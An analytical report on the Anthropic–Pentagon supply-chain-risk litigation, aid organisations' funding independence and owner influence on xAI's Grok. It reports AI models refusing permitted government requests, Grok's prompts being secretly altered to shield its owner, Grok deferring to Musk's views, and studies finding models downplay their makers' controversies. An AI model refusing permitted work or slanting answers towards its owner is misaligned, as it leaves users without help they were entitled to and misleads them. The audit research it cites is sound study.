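The limits in the usage policy were only contractual. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov has monitoring software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

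Anthropic builds some limits into each new model's weights through training. It trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, and it has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons.

The disputed "all lawful uses" clause had no direct effect on what an installed model would do. Suppose a military analyst asks the model to build profiles of thousands of Americans from their phone records. The usage policy forbids this but does not stop the model from answering, and Anthropic would probably never find out. If training has made the model unwilling, it will refuse even if Anthropic signed the clause the day before.

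Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's lack of access. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and that nobody had shown that the tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

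The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on how Claude was trained. It reasoned that the Pentagon could doubt whether Claude would perform when needed, because Anthropic admits building restrictions into the model and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had told the lawyers to forget about a "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

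The courts also read two incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The majority took refusals like these to show what restrictions could do to a government user. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other incident, Michael said, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection.

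The majority's worry about training is reasonable, because no set of tests can cover every situation in a war. But two incidents are weak evidence of a danger specific to Anthropic. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict what its models will do.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, not a company's board, should decide how the military may lawfully use its tools. An officer who breaks the rules for war or surveillance can also face punishment. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the pro-Trump think tank AFPI, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

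There is also a practical argument against such limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of them. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone, or debate whether an automatic air defence system counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". If every supplier could add its own rules, officers would have to remember dozens of rules, which might change. Axios reported that the government's lawyer told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

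Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a say in operations or objected to a particular one. It had asked for two limits, known in advance. It also argued that it knew its models' weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and were not "second-guessing" the military's expertise.

Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move Claude off its systems if it preferred another supplier, so Anthropic did not have much of a veto. The offer also narrows the dispute, because Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. The Pentagon had to justify only the actions it took beyond that choice.

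The democratic argument strongly supports the Pentagon's right to set terms for what it buys, but it does little to justify making the housing finance regulator give up Claude as well, or barring a defence contractor from using it in unrelated work. The government admitted in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and it did not defend that part of his order.

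A narrower rule could have addressed some of the practical concern. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Such a rule covers unwanted updates from any company, but not refusals that a model learned before the Pentagon installed it, which only testing can find.

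### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that agencies buy more generally. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts.

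| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under review | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it stated its limits openly | Yes, because restrictions in Claude could disrupt operations |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
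| Due process | Violated, as Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Satisfied by prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
| Result | Designation, contractor ban and government-wide ban all unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Congress passed the earlier law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Under the law's definition, the danger is that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

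The 2018 definition is wider, covering the risk that any person may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The majority held that this can include a supplier's own restrictions. The supplier's motive therefore doesn't matter, and a company can be a supply chain risk even if it limits its product openly and for honest reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin, she read the 2018 law as aimed at suppliers that might tamper with a product, and said its history concerned hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Since she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether it violated free speech. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for taking the meaning of key words from a dictionary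 when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

The words "any person" do support the majority's reading, because Congress could have written "an adversary" again and did not. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, so it is more natural to give it a similar meaning. Another problem with the majority's reading is that it might cover almost any commercial model, since even a refusal to help make nerve gas is a restriction that the supplier put there on purpose. An official would still have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

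### Whether the government retaliated

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did it serious harm, and that the speech was the cause. Under the test Judge Lin applied, the company at first has to show only that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor". The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

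Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed the company. They disagreed about what caused the designation, and each relied partly on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon gave the company a large contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term.

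Judge Lin observed that the limits on use had been in place throughout the two years in which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement, so the timing cannot show which of the two led to the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's view. He threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term, but did not ask the company to stop talking to the press.

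Michael's memo supports Lin. It says the risk increased both when Anthropic insisted on its terms and when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. She inferred that signing would not have protected the company, so its refusal could not be the whole explanation. Hegseth's post had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The majority replied that such language is seldom a good guide to whether an official acted lawfully, and that the post as a whole was about the contract.

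Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems. It explains the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors much less well, and those look more like an attempt to make an example of the company. The case before the D.C. Circuit covered only the exclusion, while Lin had to judge all of these measures together. At her hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

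### Notice and procedure

The 2018 law normally requires the government to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. An official can delay this for an "urgent national security interest", and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair opportunity to respond after the exclusion. Anthropic argued that the government was contradicting itself by also requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Requiring six more months of supply seems inconsistent with a concern that Claude might fail in the middle of an operation, although the military may have needed the time to install a replacement.

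Judge Lin found no emergency that justified acting before giving notice. She relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to answer before it applies such a label.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards specific to section 3252. The law required him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters left this out. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone prepared the assessment, and Lin concluded that officials had probably written the reasons to fit a decision he had already made.

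### How both rulings can stand

Under the 2018 law, only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to section 4713 exclusions, so Judge Lin had no power over that designation. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her decision, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. The government had appealed there against the temporary order she made in March, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

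Under the rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but it cannot punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere, and the president cannot make every other agency stop using Claude. Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic's civilian business much more than its military business.

The two courts' explanations are harder to reconcile than their orders. One found that officials punished Anthropic for speaking, and the other found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. The courts therefore give companies different answers about whether they can safely criticise a federal customer.

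### What rivals accepted

Since January, Hegseth's order has required an "any lawful use" term in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He made that claim as a negotiator, but it has some support, since OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the subject. His word is weak evidence, because OpenAI had just taken his customer. The name suggests a technical limit, such as a filter, in addition to the contract's terms. If so, the Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI a restriction that could interrupt a task, which Anthropic's usage policy could not do. Without the contract's wording, it is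 hard to tell whether the deal limits the Pentagon's use or only allows OpenAI to say that it does.

Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but no rival developer filed in its own name. Fourteen other groups of supporters also filed briefs, including 149 former judges, retired military officers, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians, investors and civil liberties groups. AFPI filed the only brief on the other side. The number of briefs does not show that Anthropic's legal argument is right, and the trade associations that supported it feared that their own members could be next. Still, many former officials and officers did not accept that national security required the exclusion.

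### The cost and the request for a rehearing

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the measures, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

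These are Anthropic's own estimates of what would have happened without the temporary order that Lin issued in March. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. The D.C. Circuit was less concerned about the financial harm in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation. It called the harm "relatively contained" and said it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

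On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority misread the 2018 law, excused the lack of notice and overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

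By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A court win might not bring the military work back. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Even Judge Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, so in court Anthropic can gain at most the right to compete for contracts that its rivals now hold.

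## Taking or refusing government money: Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross

An organisation can refuse a government's terms more easily if it doesn't need the government's money. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has arranged its finances with this in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gets most of its money from governments, but it has a legal status that almost no other aid organisation has.

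### Where the money comes from

MSF raised €2.605 billion in 2025, according to its *International Financial Report 2025* (2026). About 7.45 million people gave money, as did companies, foundations and a few public bodies. The largest public donor was the Swiss development agency, whose €12.8 million would cover less than two days of MSF's spending. About a fifth of all income came from the wills of people who had died, so those donors could not pressure MSF by threatening to stop giving.

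The ICRC received 1.76 billion Swiss francs (about €1.9 billion) in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025 Overview* lists 72 governments and the European Commission as donors, which together gave more than 1.47 billion francs. ICRC director-general Pierre Krähenbühl said the United States alone provided about a quarter of the budget, in an interview reported in Swissinfo's *No immediate US threat to ICRC funding*.

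| 2025 | MSF | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in income from 2024 | Up 10% | Down almost 15% |
| Share from governments and public bodies | 0.96% | 84% (governments and the European Commission) |
| Largest government donor | Switzerland, about 0.5% | United States, about 25% of the budget |
| Share that donors left the organisation free to spend as it chose | 88% | 32% |

As the last row shows, donors tied more than half of the ICRC's money to a particular country or a narrow purpose, so they influenced where it worked even when they asked for nothing else.

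### The 2016 refusal

MSF used to take money from European governments. In March 2016 the EU agreed with Turkey that Greece could send back people who had crossed the Aegean irregularly, and promised Turkey money in return. On 17 June MSF announced that it would stop taking funds from the EU and its member states for any project worldwide.

Daily Maverick (2016) reported that MSF had received €19 million from EU institutions and €37 million from member states in 2015. The immediate loss was smaller, because only €10 million of the €46 million that European donors, including Norway, had allocated for 2016 was in contracts MSF had yet to sign. Most of the existing contracts would run until the end of the year.

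MSF's best-known reason was moral. TheJournal.ie's *Charity rejects EU funding in protest at 'shameful' response to migrant crisis* quotes it as saying it could not accept the money "while at the same time treating the victims of their policies". More than 8,000 people, including hundreds of children without their parents, were stranded on the Greek islands. EU Reporter's *Médecins Sans Frontières will no longer take funds from European Union* reports that MSF also objected to the deal's €1 billion in humanitarian aid, which it regarded as a reward for controlling a border. Governments that give aid for that reason breach the principle of impartiality, whatever one thinks of the migration policy.

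The European Commission replied that the deal was "delivering results" because fewer people were crossing the Aegean or dying on the way. Euronews' *Medecins Sans Frontieres rejects EU funds over Europe's refugee shame* (2016) reports that the Commission also cited more than €1 billion a year in EU help for refugees, but admitted that resettlement was too slow.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside MSF. Fabrice Weissman, research director of an MSF think tank, accused the organisation of "short memory" and "moral opportunism" in the title of his article *MSF suspension of EU funds* (2016). He doubted that the decision was as simple as MSF had presented it, since aid organisations and governments have always made use of each other.

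He had a point, because it is hard to draw the line consistently. MSF refuses money from Norway as well but still accepts it from Switzerland, although both countries are outside the EU and both help pay for the EU's border agency. MSF's *2025 in figures* also lists regional councils, municipalities and health institutes in France and Luxembourg among its funders. Taking money from a town council is easy to defend because the council doesn't set asylum policy, but taking Swiss money is harder to defend.

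The refusal did little damage to MSF's budget. MSF got 92% of its money from private donors and planned to use its emergency funds to keep the affected projects going, according to International Business Times' *Doctors Without Borders (MSF) Stops Taking Funding From EU In Protest* (2016). It can still absorb a loss of that size, since its reserves equalled 7.7 months of spending at the end of 2025.

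European policy did not change. The EU kept its agreement with Turkey and made a similar one with Tunisia in 2023. In 2025, MSF was still refusing the money and still in conflict with European governments over migration. It had given up its rescue ship, the *Geo Barents*, because Italy kept sending rescue ships to distant ports, away from the places where people were drowning. MSF returned to sea in November 2025 with a smaller, faster boat.

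MSF's refusal of €56 million was unlikely to sway governments that were spending billions on the policy. Its narrower effect is that Italian ministers cannot respond to MSF's criticism of Italy's treatment of rescue ships by cancelling a grant.

### What the Red Cross's legal status protects

The ICRC cannot afford to refuse government money like that. It relies instead on protections that states have granted it, and each protection covers only part of its work.

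States gave the ICRC its role in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols and the statutes of the Red Cross movement. The ICRC argues in *Our finances* that this status lets it function independently of governments. In a war between states, the conventions entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, but in a civil war the ICRC may only offer its services. It visited 5,572 prisoners of war in 2025.

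Even when the ICRC has a clear legal right to visit detainees, it can do so only if their captors let it in. Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Hamas did not let the ICRC visit the hostages in Gaza. The ICRC was still useful to both sides when they agreed on releases. It had helped transfer 192 hostages and 3,474 detainees by the end of 2025, according to its *Humanity in action* (2026).

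**Agreements with host states.** The ICRC signs agreements with many of the countries where it works. These typically give it immunity from lawsuits and protect its offices and files from searches, much like an embassy's. That makes it harder for police to seize a list of detainees or for a court to freeze a bank account. But a government can end the agreement, as Nicaragua did in 2023, and the ICRC closed its office there.

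When ICRC delegates find evidence of torture or attacks on civilians, they normally raise it confidentially with the people responsible. In 2025 the organisation did this in 84% of the places where it worked. By its own assessment, 80% of these approaches were positively received, though a positive reception does not mean that prisoners were then treated better.

Confidentiality helps the ICRC keep talking to people whom others have denounced, but the public cannot tell what it knows or whether its private warnings work. MSF speaks out publicly instead. It spent €57 million on raising awareness in 2025, and it calls Israel's conduct in Gaza "genocide". Funding from private donors lets MSF make such statements, though making them may reduce its access.

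A prison governor who admits an ICRC delegate needs to know that the delegate will not later testify for the prosecution. In 1999 prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness. The judges did not allow it, holding that international law entitles the ICRC to keep confidential what its staff learn in their work. The International Criminal Court later adopted a similar rule. It cannot make ICRC staff disclose this information unless the ICRC agrees or has already made it public.

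Prosecutors can still get the same facts from someone else under the rule, and it does not bind national courts, where the ICRC depends on host agreements and local law. MSF and AI companies have no equally broad privilege, and a court can order an AI company to hand over its users' conversations.

These protections concern what the ICRC does and knows, but none of them obliges a government to fund it. Contributions are voluntary, and the ICRC warns that there is "no guarantee" they will continue.

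### The cost of depending on governments

The ICRC was in financial trouble before the United States began dismantling its aid programme. *Confederation supports Red Cross with 56 million francs in 2024* (The Swiss Times, 2024) reports that a funding crisis in 2023 forced the ICRC to make significant cuts. Krähenbühl said in early 2025 that the budget had fallen by CHF 700 million to CHF 2.1 billion during two years of "very severe crisis". The ICRC had also planned to cut 4,000 jobs over two years.

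American money for the ICRC came through the State Department, so the closure of USAID did not stop it directly. But the United States supplied a quarter of the ICRC's budget, and uncertainty about American intentions was enough to make the ICRC freeze recruitment and take other measures worth CHF 50 million before it had lost any American funding. The ICRC also answered a US government questionnaire about how relevant its work was.

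Total contributions to the ICRC then fell by about CHF 300 million in 2025. Governments and the European Commission had supplied 90% of the money in 2024, so their contributions must have fallen by about a fifth. Private giving rose by 30%, but this offset only a small part of the loss. The ICRC set its 2026 budget at CHF 1.8 billion, 17% below its initial 2025 budget, according to its *Appeal 2026 Overview* (2026). It also announced that it would cut at least 2,900 positions, about 16% of its workforce. Devex's *The Red Cross is losing thousands of jobs* lists the United States, Britain and Germany among the donors whose cuts were responsible.

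Several European governments wanted to spend more on defence, and there is no good evidence that these donors were trying to change what the ICRC said or whom it helped. The unrestricted share of the ICRC's income reached a record 32%. The ICRC lost a lot of capacity but, as far as outsiders can tell, little freedom to decide how to use what remained.

Organisations that relied on USAID had a worse year. The United States froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then shut the agency down. Médecins du Monde's *2025 Annual Report* puts the cancelled funding at $75.9 billion, though this appears to be the full value of multi-year grants and contracts, so the loss in any one year was smaller. The World Food Programme, which received nearly half of its 2024 funding from the United States, told staff in spring 2025 that it would cut its workforce by 25% to 30%. By the end of the year, UN humanitarian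 aid had reached 25 million fewer people than in 2024, according to The Irish Times (2025).

Because of its independence, MSF lost no American grants, but other organisations' patients still came to its clinics. Shipments of therapeutic milk to Somalia stopped for months. Admissions of severely malnourished children to the facilities MSF supports there rose by 73% in the first nine months of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the end of USAID led to the cancellation of an order for 100,000 kits for treating rape survivors, and MSF bought HIV drugs it had not planned to buy.

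### How donors influence where aid goes

Governments' political interests affect where they send aid. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held one of the council's ten rotating seats, and UN aid rose by 8%. Aid rose when countries joined the council and fell when they left, so a sudden change in need is an unlikely explanation. The UN increase seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had a lot of influence. So a donor's political interests can also affect where a humanitarian agency sends aid.

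News coverage also affects government relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with an unrelated big story, such as the Olympic Games.

Private donors watch the same news, and after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 they gave MSF so much money that it asked the public to stop giving for that disaster. MSF's accounts for 2025 show that donors still favour some countries over others. The table compares the money donors restricted to each country with what MSF spent on its programmes there.

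| Country or territory | Restricted by donors | MSF's spending | Restricted money as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | €76.7m | €121m | 63% |
| Sudan | €40.7m | €135m | 30% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | €22.8m | €141m | 16% |
| Nigeria | €7.9m | €90m | 9% |
| South Sudan | €7.7m | €113m | 7% |

MSF's donors earmarked ten times as much money for Palestine as for South Sudan, where war had resumed and the worst cholera outbreak in the country's history was in its second year. MSF could still spend almost as much in South Sudan as in Palestine because nearly nine-tenths of its income was unrestricted. The earmarked sums are an imperfect measure of donors' wishes, since they include some grants from foundations and public bodies and partly reflect which appeals MSF chose to run. But the figures suggest that whether money is unrestricted matters more for protecting neglected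 places than whether it is private.

The ICRC's largest operation in 2025 was in Ukraine, followed by Israel and the occupied territories. Ukraine was not among MSF's ten largest. Europe and Central Asia accounted for 14% of the ICRC's field spending and 3% of MSF's programme spending, while Africa accounted for 40% of the ICRC's and 60% of MSF's. European governments may well have led the ICRC to spend more in response to the war nearest to them.

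There are other explanations, though. The war in Ukraine is between two states, so it involves prisoners of war, whom the conventions entrust to the ICRC. Ukraine also has a working health system, which gives a medical charity less to do. The ICRC says flexible money pays for its response in crises that get little attention from donors or the media. If so, the test for donor influence would be whether its spending moves towards such crises as the flexible share of its funding rises.

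### Whether private money buys independence

MSF's funding model makes it independent of donor governments but doesn't give it access to the places where it wants to work. In 2025 Libya suspended the work of MSF and other organisations that help migrants. MSF could not enter parts of Syria for the decade before the Assad government fell. Israel let MSF's registration expire in the dispute over staff lists, although MSF took no money from any government involved in the war.

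Meanwhile the ICRC, whose largest donor was the United States, helped carry out exchanges between Israel and Hamas and was in contact with most of the armed groups it tracked. It also got permission to build a field hospital in Rafah. Armed groups and governments seem to care less about who funds an aid organisation than about what it does, what it says in public and whether it is useful to them. Funding can still be decisive where people already suspect an organisation of working for the enemy, as many local Taliban commanders did.

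Private money is also expensive to raise. MSF spent €398 million on fundraising in 2025, about as much as it spent on its programmes in Congo, Sudan and Palestine combined. Although MSF has a famous name and half a century of practice, its treasurer still describes the fundraising market as increasingly competitive. A small Yemeni charity cannot raise money this way. Private donors also could not have replaced USAID, since MSF's entire income is small compared with the American funding that disappeared.

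Private donors can also set conditions. The Foundation for the ICRC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a single foundation in Geneva gave CHF 100 million for the ICRC's digital transformation from 2024 to 2027. Nothing suggests that this gift did harm, but an organisation that relied on such gifts would have to worry about its donor's wishes much as the ICRC worries about Washington's. MSF is hard to pressure because its money comes from millions of people who mostly let it decide how to spend it. AI companies also run largely on private money, but much of it comes from a few investors who expect a return.

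## Investors and owners of AI companies

Unlike donors to MSF, who get no vote in return for their money, investors in an AI company usually get part ownership. The best-documented changes to a chatbot's answers come from xAI, which makes Grok and has a controlling owner, Elon Musk.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok model, in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Musk would decide the outcome of shareholder votes and could elect a majority of the board. Other shareholders therefore could not outvote him over Grok.

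### Four changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025 Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found the line by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, and then to show its reasoning. VentureBeat credits the discovery to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

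Even if all of that is true, one employee was able to change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner, and did so thinking it would help. An owner may not need to give an order if his staff guess what he wants.

In May 2025, Grok began answering posts on X about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk and Trump were promoting this unfounded claim at the time (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Users noticed immediately because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. According to IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that someone had got around the company's existing review of prompt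 changes. xAI reversed the change, promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The July incident followed a change that xAI made openly. Over the 4 July weekend, it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI later blamed a code update on 7 July that had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

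Both explanations could be right, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The old instructions came in through separate code, so someone who read only the published prompt might have missed them. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's instructions and its training material, which included posts on X, probably both played a part. Musk openly took part in choosing that material. In June he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and some users replied that second-hand smoke does not exist.

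Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to name, in one word, the side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched Musk's posts, and it then answered "Israel" (Willison (2025), in *Grok*). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

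The system prompt contained no instruction to look to Musk when someone asked for Grok's opinion. Willison guessed that Grok did so because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok compared both sides' arguments. xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

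An experiment on other companies' models makes that explanation more plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that when researchers gave a model an identity, it favoured the matching AI company and that company's chief executive. A model may therefore favour its owner even if nobody intended it to, though the developer still has to find and correct the problem.

### What audits found in 2026

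The published prompts for Grok can't reveal a slant that comes from its training or from the websites it searches, so outsiders have to look for one in Grok's answers.

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

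GPT's choices were even more lopsided than Grok's, and there is no sign that an OpenAI shareholder asked for them, so Grok's choices alone don't show that Musk influenced it. Grok's lean seems to depend heavily on its searches. Its results included posts from X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Musk could still influence Grok through X, which he owns and which is one of its main sources. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests, so the prompts on GitHub may not include everything that steers its answers.

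OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) give a second reason for caution in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only how the asker described themselves. All six leaned left by default, but part of that lean came from the models adapting to the kind of person who seemed to be testing them. A voter who mentions their own politics might get different advice than Convovo did.

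Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, offers a better test of favouritism because every reader sees the same text. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, the Grokipedia version scored as more conservative for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats.

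This no longer looks like a preference for Republicans once one takes account of how the politicians voted in Congress. On both sites, more conservative politicians have biographies that seem to have more conservative authors, but the relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians are further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative are further right, as if a supporter had written each one. Koch and Posztos also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it had not. The two groups' biographies had shifted by almost the same amount. The software can't always distinguish an author who shares a view from one who describes it, and another company's model might write the same way. But these results are real evidence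 against the suspicion that Musk uses Grokipedia to help his candidates.

The evidence that models favour the companies that make them is stronger, and it isn't limited to Grok. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favourably each model discussed them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own maker's controversies compared with other companies'. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not measurably do so. On a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (complete loyalty), xAI's models scored 0.15. One of the stories was about Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts. When the researchers asked Grok 4.3 how they should change their behaviour towards xAI in response, it answered "No changes needed" and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk".

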